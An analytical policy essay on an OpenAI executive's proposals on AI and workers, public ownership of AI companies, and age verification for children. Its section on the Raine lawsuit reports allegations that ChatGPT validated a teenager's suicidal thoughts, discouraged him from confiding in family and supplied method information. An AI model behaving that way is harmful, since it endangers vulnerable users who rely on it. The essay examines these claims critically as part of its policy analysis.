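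The trial recorded time spent on email and did not measure what the workers produced. The best evidence on output comes from call centers. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Newer and weaker agents improved most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Few jobs have output that is so easy to count, so it would be risky to apply the 15% figure to managers or nurses.

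Self-reports of productivity can be badly wrong. In a July 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterward believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date. When METR repeated the trial with newer ones, early 2026 results suggested a speedup, with a wide margin of error, but METR considered the results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The gap between belief and measurement in the first trial is still a good reason not to base wage policy on surveys of users.

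The most useful evidence on sharing comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reports average time savings of about 3% and no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours. It estimates that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains went to workers as higher pay. At 7%, a worker on $60,000 who becomes 3% more productive gets about $126 more a year. The data end in 2024, and pay may catch up as AI improves and contracts are renewed. But so far the findings support Lehane's worry that workers won't automatically share in the gains, and suggest that he needed a stronger remedy.

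### Who should do the reporting

Employers know much more than AI companies about hours, pay and layoffs, and a bill in Congress would make them report some of it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. Large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled. The department would publish the results. The bill went to the Senate committee that handles labor.

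It would count jobs but not measure productivity, which Lehane wants tracked. It also relies on employers to decide whether AI caused a layoff. Some would rather blame AI than admit to falling sales, and others would rather not mention AI. Asking employers for total output, hours and pay, and leaving economists to work out the causes, would avoid some of this bias. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI supports "workforce transparency measures" without naming a bill, and points out that it already publishes data on how workers use its tools.

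Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's research team, left in September 2025, four months before Lehane's essay. His departure raised the question of whether OpenAI can be trusted to publish data that reflects badly on AI. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on reporting by WIRED. At least one other member of the team had also left. Gizmodo noted that Cunningham went to METR. It also mentioned the OpenAI team's recent finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

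OpenAI rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told Lapowsky that the team produces "rigorous analysis", and that Lehane believes the company must be "first to truth and come with solutions". She also credited Lehane, presumably as evidence of his seriousness, with pushing to hire Aaron Chatterji, the chief economist who runs the team. Chatterji, a former chief economist at the Commerce Department, is a credible choice, but Lehane, who is responsible for OpenAI's political strategy, helped choose the person who oversees its economic findings.

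Cunningham declined to comment to Lapowsky, and the accounts of the dispute don't identify a particular result that OpenAI suppressed. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's published numbers are wrong, but better evidence that outsiders can't tell what they leave out. That matters more if Congress uses the numbers to decide which workers need help.

Outside researchers could check reported productivity gains. In 2025, OpenAI announced a 12-month collaboration to develop measures of AI's effect on jobs and productivity, but based it at its own workshop in Washington. A stronger arrangement would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics the underlying records, with privacy protections, and let it publish whatever it found. The bureau already collects confidential data from employers on those terms.

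### Efficiency dividends

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed "efficiency dividends for workers", under which employers would turn AI-driven productivity gains into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours. This would share the gains within each workplace, unlike the public ownership Lehane suggests in his third proposal.

The most specific proposal for sharing the gains is a four-day week. In the plan quoted by NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*, governments would encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay while keeping output and service steady. If the trial worked, the hours saved would become a permanently shorter week or paid time off. OpenAI also suggests "benefits bonuses" tied to productivity.

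A four-day week means doing 40 hours' work in 32, which requires a 25% rise in output per hour. Users in the email trial saved three hours a week, and OpenAI's own figure of 40 to 60 minutes a day comes to between three and five hours a week, short of the eight needed. Some employers have managed a four-day week without AI, often by cutting meetings, so combining AI with such changes might work in offices. It is much less likely to work in a hospital or a restaurant, where somebody has to be there on the fifth day.

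The dividends are also voluntary. An employer short of staff might offer them to attract people, and a strong union might win them in a contract, but an employer with plenty of applicants has little reason to share the gain. Many of the workers most worried about AI work for employers of this last kind. OpenAI's June agenda mentions portable benefits, tax changes, public wealth funds and safety nets as parts of a more ambitious plan for workers, but omits efficiency dividends.

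Candidates may not have heard many demands for these policies either. In a 5,000-person survey published in OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), 16% of the general population backed workers getting a share of the gains if AI makes their workplace more productive. Support was 25% among people in jobs that OpenAI expects to be in greater demand. Respondents were probably choosing priorities from a list, since it is hard to believe that 84% of Americans oppose the idea.

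### Licensing

Of the four requests, only licensing reform could raise pay directly, by letting people do more valuable work. Lehane's examples are a union electrician who takes on some of the engineering for a new house and a home health worker who provides primary care. He thinks both would need only "modest reforms". States issue most of these licenses, so a candidate for governor or a state legislature could do more to reform them than a candidate for Congress.

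Many states already let builders put up ordinary houses without an engineer's approval, so the change would mostly affect unusual designs, where mistakes are also more likely. The electrician is the easier case. Some evidence suggests that licensing electricians raises their wages more than it improves safety. *Life, Limbs, and Licensing* (Morris Kleiner and Kyoung Won Park, 2014) found that stricter state rules for electricians were associated with higher pay and had little effect on their injuries. But injuries to electricians are an incomplete measure of safety, because bad wiring or a badly designed beam mainly endangers the people who live in the house.

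The health worker is a much bigger leap. Federal rules require home health aides at Medicare-certified agencies to have at least 75 hours of training. Supporters of looser rules usually cite research on nurse practitioners, who have graduate degrees. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that letting nurse practitioners work more independently reduced the price of a child's checkup by 3% to 16%, with no sign of harm to infants. But *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), by David Chan and Yiqun Chen, compared nurse practitioners with doctors in veterans' emergency departments and found that patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions.

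Neither study involved AI, and good software might well close some of the gap between an aide and a nurse. To find out, a state should let aides use AI to handle a short list of routine problems, require a clinician to be on call, and compare the results with ordinary care. The state would also have to settle who is liable when an aide follows bad advice from the software. OpenAI's September paper is more cautious than Lehane here, recommending only that employers and governments recognize "demonstrated outputs and portable skills" alongside degrees and titles.

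If AI makes an engineer's license "a barrier to the opportunities AI can unlock", it can do the same to an electrician's license, and a handyman using a good chatbot could then compete for the electrician's work. Licensing tends to raise license holders' pay, so some of the union members Lehane hopes to win over would have reason to oppose the reform once it reached their own trade.

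## Public-benefit companies and public ownership

Lehane's third proposal is the most radical in his essay because, unlike raising pay, it would change who owns AI companies. He first asks candidates to "build on existing public-benefit structures" so that companies developing frontier models (the most capable ones) help pay for training, workers' moves into new jobs and "shared prosperity". He calls savings accounts for newborns, or profits set aside for retraining, "good starts". He then goes much further, asking readers to imagine a new kind of company in which "the public holds roughly one-third ownership, alongside investors and employees".

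Lehane leaves almost all of the design open. He doesn't say who would hold the shares for the public, whether the shares would carry votes, whether anyone would receive a dividend, or whether existing companies would have to convert. His only evidence that the idea is realistic is OpenAI, which he says put "about 30% of the business" into a foundation that "also governs the company".

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

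A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with an extra duty. OpenAI's public benefit corporation is a Delaware company, so the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter governs it. The company must name at least one public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. This mostly protects directors who want to do some good, by making it harder for shareholders to sue them for giving up profit, and does much less to compel directors who don't want to.

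The directors decide where the balance lies. If they are well informed and have no conflict of interest, they have met their duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve of the decision. The intended beneficiaries can't sue, because directors owe them no legal duty. Shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the company. If its shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2%. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, so 2% would be about $17 billion of stock. O’Brien (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June to list its shares. A listing would lower the threshold to $2 million, which is still far more stock than a laid-off worker with a retirement account would typically own.

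The law also sets no minimum spending on the public benefit. A company could name worker retraining as its benefit, spend 0.01% of its revenue on it and probably comply, provided that its directors had considered the matter properly. The company has to report its progress only every two years, and only to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more. Two of the leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were already public benefit corporations when Lehane wrote. If he wants them to fund training, a law would be more useful if it required them to spend a percentage of revenue or profit on it, and Congress could apply that requirement to companies of any legal form.

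### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in health, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected to ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025 and completed the restructuring on 28 October, less than three months before Lehane's essay.

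The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, came out of it with 26% of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft had about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had 47%. Lehane's "about 30%" is four percentage points too high, a difference worth about $20 billion at the time. He may have been counting the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares later, but the Foundation gets those shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. PitchBook (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares are involved, so investors can't calculate how much the warrant would dilute them. Outsiders also can't check whether the Foundation's stake would ever reach 30%. The stake shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new stock to others. A funding round that sold a tenth of the company would reduce it from 26% to 23.4%.

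Lehane's word "allocating" is more misleading than his number, because it suggests that a company gave part of itself to charity. The nonprofit already controlled the business and had a claim on all profits above the cap. It gave up that claim, and some of its control, for the 26% and the warrant. Whether this was a good trade depends on what the old claim was worth. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign against the original plan, puts the nonprofit's earlier direct stake at only about 2%. It compares the nonprofit's reported $30 billion share under the first proposal with $130 billion in the final deal. But the campaigners say nobody can assess the deal fully without details of the caps and the warrant. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes an argument that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with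 more than half the shares. That argument is quite plausible if AI becomes as valuable as OpenAI tells its investors it might.

The claim that the Foundation governs the company is better supported. The Foundation owns special Class N shares, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the powers that come with them. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell itself or create most new classes of shares that vote on directors. On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests, which is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

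The two attorneys general obtained these terms in exchange for not opposing the restructuring. California's agreement also requires public progress reports at least once a year, and 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists advance notice of significant governance changes. OpenAI's structure is considerably stronger than that of a standard public benefit corporation, mostly because state officials had the power to challenge the deal. A law that only encouraged companies to become public benefit corporations would not reproduce that strength.

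The weak point is board membership. At the restructuring, all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the head of the safety committee. The attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards have to supervise themselves. According to Not For Private Gain, other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

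Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". That slightly overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023. But he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, so the episode is poor evidence that the Foundation could overrule the company's staff and investors in a serious dispute.

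### A foundation and the public

The public would not own OpenAI even if the Foundation had complete control of it. The Foundation's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", whom the Delaware attorney general represents in law. No American can vote for its directors, sell a share in it or claim a payment. The Foundation has no obligation to distribute its $130 billion, which would come to about $16 each for the world's roughly 8 billion people.

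The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose where its money goes. They first committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Both may be excellent causes, and medical research could easily do more good than a small payment to everyone. But a candidate who promised voters one-third of an AI company and delivered a medical charity would have to justify the difference. An attorney general can go to court if the directors betray the mission, but voters have no comparable way to ask for retraining money instead of research grants.

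### The public wealth fund

OpenAI's April 2026 industrial policy paper replaced the one-third stake with a "Public Wealth Fund". In the passage that Gardels quotes, the fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. The fund would hold the shares, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". OpenAI doesn't specify who would vote the shares. It also doesn't require any company to contribute, and instead has policymakers and AI companies "work together" on how to seed the fund.

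OpenAI's wording allows the fund to receive either shares from companies or tax money from Congress. If companies gave it their shares, the fund would resemble Lehane's proposal, but if Congress gave it tax money, the public would be buying AI stock at market prices, possibly from the investors Lehane wants it to join as a shareholder.

The fund has one clear advantage over a stake in the AI companies alone, because it would also invest in businesses that use AI. Competition may make AI cheap, in which case much of the profit could go to the banks, hospitals and shops that use it. Someone who owned a third of OpenAI would miss most of that profit. In the same paper, OpenAI also recommended that frontier companies adopt "mission-aligned corporate governance", which is close to the public-benefit structures Lehane started with.

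The fund was still an idea at the end of 2026. OpenAI's June agenda doesn't propose a size, a manager or a source of money for it. OpenAI is funding a study of ownership by the European Centre for International Political Economy, which will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership, citizen investment and pension-based ownership.

### The 5% stake

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Altman wanted other leading American AI developers to contribute the same share, according to the Reuters account that CTV News published. The shares would go into a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state-owned corporation that invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but a person familiar with the proposal told Axios that it was at a very preliminary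 stage (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

The idea predates Lehane's essay. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* cites a report by the news site NOTUS that Altman pitched government shareholdings to Trump in 2025. Lehane may well have known about this when he defended public ownership against the charge of "pie-in-the-sky thinking". But the figure in the reported talks was 5%, less than a sixth of the one-third he gave candidates. At OpenAI's March valuation, 5% was worth about $42.6 billion and one-third was worth $284 billion.

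A government-created fund would hold the shares. American households would benefit through dividends or, as Axios suggests, through shares in "Trump accounts", the children's investment accounts created under Trump's 2025 tax law. The second option would be fairly close to Lehane's savings accounts for newborns. The reports leave open who would vote the shares. Joining would be voluntary, and none of OpenAI's rivals had clearly agreed to it. Reuters' sources said Anthropic had not discussed giving the government a stake, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company*.

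The timing made the offer look bad. A week earlier, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request. Investors told Axios that the proposal read like a "PR stunt", and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favor. Altman's earlier interest in the idea is evidence that he didn't invent it to get a model released. Still, officials should probably not negotiate for a share of a company in the same month that they are deciding when it may sell its product.

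A deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios. The government took its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 under the CHIPS Act, a semiconductor manufacturing law, and no equivalent law covers AI developers. There was no sign of such an act or a signed agreement by early December 2026.

### Sanders's bill

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, argues that AI companies built their products from books, code, art and conversations that belong to humanity, mostly without permission or payment. He concludes that the public should share in the wealth, as it does with oil wealth in Norway and Alaska.

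Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that governments in Norway and Alaska already owned or controlled the oil (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). This is a good reply to the comparison. Most of the books and code had individual owners, so Sanders's argument supports paying authors and programmers at least as well as it supports paying the Treasury. A simpler case for a public stake, which doesn't depend on where the training data came from, is that AI may make a few people extremely rich and put many others out of work.

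The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would require companies to pay a tax in newly issued shares if they receive more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. The tax would give the Treasury 50% of each company. A company with other lines of business would first have to split off the AI part within 90 days.

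The shares would go into a fund at the Treasury, and a seven-member commission would vote them. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would also appoint as many representatives to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year, less running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care, education and housing.

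The bill would also override much of the structure that Lehane wants to build on. The fund's board representatives could put worker welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of profit, regardless of what public benefit corporation law requires. Because companies would have to issue shares in every existing class, the Treasury would apparently get half of OpenAI's Class N shares, and the Foundation would no longer appoint the board alone.

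Sanders describes the tax as "one-time", but the bill also taxes later share issues, to keep the public's stake from shrinking. This matters a great deal to companies that raise money constantly. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, and the fund's half is worth $50 billion. The company then raises $10 billion from new investors, making it worth $110 billion. The fund must still own half, so its stake rises to $55 billion, though it paid nothing. The new investors will insist on $10 billion of stock for their money, so the other private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. In effect, half of all new investment would go to the public. Sanders may think that is fair, but it would make building data centers with investors' money much more expensive.

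*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in the country over $1,000 annually. Most of the fund's $7 trillion would have to come from companies other than the best-known AI developers. Anthropic was worth $965 billion, according to Newsday (2026). Half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI together would be worth about $0.9 trillion, around an eighth of the fund. The rest would presumably come mainly from chipmakers, data center owners and the AI divisions of large technology companies.

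The bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that in mid-August it still had one sponsor and had not left the Senate Finance Committee. It probably hasn't moved since. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to introduce it again.

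### What each stake would be worth

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, the US has 340 million people, and everyone has an equal claim on the public's shares. A 5% stake is then worth:

$1 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 340 million ≈ $147 a person

That is a thousandth of the $147,000 income Lehane wants families to reach. The larger stakes are worth more, but all of these are paper values, and the cash people receive depends on what the company pays out. The table uses an assumed dividend of 1% of the share price, which would not be unusual for a large, profitable American company. Many AI companies pay no dividend because they lose money.

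| Public stake | Paper value per person | Cash per person each year at a 1% dividend | New shares issued for every 100 existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $147 | $1.47 | 5.3 |
| One-third | $980 | $9.80 | 50 |
| Half | $1,471 | $14.71 | 100 |

The last column assumes that the company creates new shares for the public, as the Sanders bill would require. To give the public a fraction *s* of the company, it must issue *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) new shares for each existing share, so giving the public half the company requires 100 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

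This would dilute the OpenAI Foundation's stake along with every other shareholder's. The foundation's 26% would fall to 24.7% if the public got 5%, to about 17.3% if it got one-third, and to 13% under the Sanders bill. Part of the public's gain would therefore come from the charity that Lehane offers as his precedent.

These sums are far from an income, as a comparison with Alaska's payments shows. The state paid residents $1,000 each in 2025, a bad year, and $3,284 in 2022, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. The entire value of a 5% stake in one trillion-dollar company, divided among all Americans, would be about a seventh of the 2025 payment. Stakes in several companies would be worth more, and the companies might grow a great deal. But if the aim is to support people who lose their jobs, paying everyone a few dollars a year is a poor way to do it.

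### Income and control

Shares usually carry both a claim on profits and a vote, and supporters of public ownership disagree about which they want. Sanders wants both. He told Newsday that people like Altman and Trump might think "maybe we'll buy off the public" with 5% of profits, while his own bill would let the public block harmful decisions. The reported offer was 5% of the shares rather than 5% of profits, and a company can make profits for years without paying them out. Altman and Sanders met in June and remained far apart on the size of the stake, according to people in the room.

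The rights to income and control can go to different people. Non-voting shares would give the public income without any control, while a "golden share" gives its holder special veto rights without the income. The Trump administration took a golden share in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel. OpenAI also separates the two rights, since its Foundation has about a quarter of the company's value but the sole right to appoint the board.

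Lehane appeals to both money and a public voice. His promise that "when AI companies win, Americans win, too" is about money, but he also complains that doomers would leave decisions to "an autocratic few" and says that everyone should have a voice. A one-third stake without voting rights would provide no voice. With ordinary voting rights at OpenAI, it would provide a limited one. A holder of slightly more than a third of the votes could stop other shareholders from removing a director by a two-thirds vote, but could not appoint one.

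The government can also control what companies do through regulation, and take a share of their profits through taxes, without owning any part of them. Axios reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to the 5% proposal with "JUST. TAX. THEM." The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits, which is rather like holding a large non-voting stake.

The best argument for shares over a tax is that an AI company may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars long before it owes any tax on its profits. But to get cash from its shares, a fund has to sell them, borrow against them or wait for dividends. The 5% payout that Sanders describes would require $350 billion a year from his $7 trillion fund. If dividends alone covered that, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, because the fund would own only half the shares. Roll Call reports that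 Sanders acknowledged many of the companies are not profitable.

It is unclear whether the fund could sell its shares. Roll Call reports that it couldn't, but the bill specifies only that payouts must not "require" a sale, which seems to let the commission choose to sell. LPE Project, a publication on law and political economy, assumes regular sales and argues that the stake is large enough for the public to keep its influence. That would be true for a while, but if the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares each year and companies issued no new ones, its holding would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and the public would have given up a good deal of control in exchange for income.

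### A government that owns what it regulates

The most serious objection to public ownership is that the government is supposed to police these companies. DeHaven points out that it "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them", and argues that it cannot stay neutral if it is also a shareholder. If the government had owned OpenAI stock during the GPT-5.6 dispute, for example, its decision on whether to delay the model would also have affected the value of its own investment.

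The financial incentive would be small with a 5% stake. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the public would lose about $4.3 billion, which is less than $13 a person and tiny relative to the federal budget. The incentive would be much larger with a 50% stake in the whole industry, especially if every voter received an annual payment from it, because few politicians would want to announce a safety rule that reduced those payments.

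A fund with independent managers and no voting rights would reduce this conflict, but it would also remove the control Sanders wants. His proposal instead requires the commission to pursue public safety and bans its members from owning AI stock. These rules address members' personal interests better than they address political pressure.

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, adds that one owner would have directors at competing companies. The Clayton Act, an antitrust law, generally bars a person from serving on the boards of two competitors, because they might coordinate. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals. The forum has a point. Index funds already own large parts of many competing companies, but they don't fill boards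 with people working toward a shared agenda.

Public ownership might also encourage people to believe that the government would rescue a failing AI company. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could pay for one another way. Sanders told Newsday that the public would lose nothing even if AI turned out to be a bubble and burst. The public would not have paid for its shares, but people and services that had come to rely on the payments would lose money quickly, because the bill bases each year's payout on average values within that year. Many university endowments average over several years to avoid this. OpenAI's more diversified fund would soften the effect of a crash in AI stocks and would probably create less pressure for a rescue.

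### Dilution and the law

Existing shareholders would bear the cost of any free public stake. A 5% stake would dilute their holdings about as much as an ordinary funding round, but the company would receive no money. A 50% stake would reduce a 10% holding to 5%, and its owner would probably pay less for shares in the next company. Supporters can reply that investors have done extremely well from AI and that, as LPE Project argues, the tax needs no public money, unlike the company stakes that Trump has bought. This is a reasonable defense of taking some stake, but it doesn't establish that half is the right amount or that investors would keep funding American companies on the same scale.

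Other governments might want the same deal. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Reuters that governments could be expected to demand similar stakes as a condition of market access. If ten countries each received 5%, together they would own half the company. An American law could forbid the company to grant such stakes, but it couldn't force Europe or India to let the company's products in.

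A compulsory transfer would face a legal challenge. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and courts usually give Congress a lot of freedom over taxes. His case is also stronger because companies would issue new shares, so no investor would have to hand over existing ones. Investors would argue that losing half of their claim on a company is a taking, whatever Congress calls it. There is little precedent for a tax paid with half of a company, so the outcome is hard to predict.

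A voluntary stake avoids that problem, but directors would have to justify giving away shareholders' property. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public's interests against shareholders' returns, so OpenAI or Anthropic could defend giving away a 5% stake more easily than Meta or Alphabet could.

Lehane could have built his one-third company around the same advantage. Congress could create the form, make it optional, and offer companies that chose it benefits such as public land, loans or grants. The Trump administration has already turned federal grants into shares in chip and mineral companies. The public would then be paying for its stake, so Congress would have to decide whether one-third of an AI company was worth the price.

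## Age verification and other rules for children

Lehane's fourth proposal asks for mandatory age verification, time limits and "no companion bots" for children, all within one national standard. He says America failed to require age checks in the social media era, and he wants parents to have "real tools and real control". Much of this proposal, unlike public ownership, had become law in California by the end of 2026.

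Lehane doesn't define a companion bot, and the effect of a ban would depend on the definition. California law counts a chatbot as a companion if it gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect that definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. A ban that used it could keep teenagers off ChatGPT, which Lehane surely didn't intend, since he also asks for AI tools that help children learn. A ban limited to products marketed as friends or partners would avoid that problem, but a teenager could still ask an ordinary chatbot to act as one.

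### How age checks work

Any rule that treats children differently requires a way to tell who is a child, which is generally called age assurance. Lehane's word, "verify", usually refers to the strictest kind, a document check.

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driver's license, software reads the date of birth, and a live selfie shows whether the document belongs to the person holding it. This gives an exact age but also reveals the user's name and often their address. The check fails when someone borrows or forges an ID, and it shuts out adults who don't have one. Few 13-year-olds carry government photo ID, so in practice the check can only prove that someone is an adult, and the service has to treat everyone who doesn't complete it as a possible child.

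Face-based estimation guesses a user's age from a selfie or a short video, without needing a name. Even good software is often wrong by a few years, so it can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A company can require users to look at least 25, which stops most minors but sends many younger adults to a document check. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, found in 2024 that the errors also vary with a person's sex and region of birth. People can also trick the software, as British users did in 2025 when they got past a face check on Discord, a chat service, by showing it a video game character.

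In behavioral age prediction, a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from how they use their account. This is convenient because users don't have to provide anything, but it requires analyzing everyone's habits and sometimes the subjects they discuss. The estimate is likely to be wrong for a teacher who asks about homework all day or a 16-year-old who writes like an adult, and there is little data to base it on when an account is new.

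### OpenAI's age prediction

On 20 January, the day after Lehane's essay, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would use the behavioral method. The model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how use changes over time. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversations as a signal. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the version for teenagers, which reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and sexual or romantic role play. In August, OpenAI relaunched that version as a separate experience, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

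OpenAI therefore verifies ages mainly when an adult appeals. The adult starts the check in the account settings, and an outside company, Persona, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI never receives them, but it may receive the person's date of birth. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting the age of that account's user. This is fair to adults, but a teenager who gets an adult to take the selfie can presumably avoid the restrictions permanently.

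TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adult subscribers who were placed in the teen version and resented having to send a selfie to get out. OpenAI had promised in January that such users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. In November, its help page said adults could verify at any time if a new age prediction had moved them into the teen version. But it also said that verification wasn't available for every account, and that a fault in the mobile apps was showing the option to people who couldn't use it.

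OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rates. The best figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At times the system classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would have misclassified about 12 million of them.

The misses mattered more because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic text chats. The Star's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the mode was due in the first quarter of the year. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed it. In early March the company postponed it indefinitely, partly because of technical problems and internal concerns. The 12% figure may well have improved since then.

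The share of minors missed is only half of what anyone would need to judge the system. As an illustration, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors, and its model wrongly flags 5% of adults and misses 10% of minors:

- Adults restricted by mistake: 90 million × 0.05 = 4.5 million
- Minors left unrestricted: 10 million × 0.10 = 1 million

The teen version would then contain 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults. One in three of its users would be an adult, even though the model classified 95% of adults correctly. The company could identify more minors by acting on weaker evidence, but it would also restrict more adults.

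Companies have a commercial incentive to err toward classifying users as adults. Adults wrongly placed in the teen version complain, may cancel their subscriptions and don't see ads, while a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has no reason to report the mistake. A useful law would therefore require companies to test their age-prediction models on people whose ages are known, and to publish the share of adults misclassified as minors and the share of minors misclassified as adults.

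### The Raine lawsuit

Much of the political pressure for these rules came from the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. Matthew Raine testified in the Senate that September.

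OpenAI denied in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that he had a history of suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent and barred users from getting around safety measures. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing.

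The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still make things worse in between. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The argument about terms of use may help OpenAI in court, but it is politically awkward because relying on an age rule without checking users' ages strengthens the case for a law requiring checks.

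### California's ballot measures

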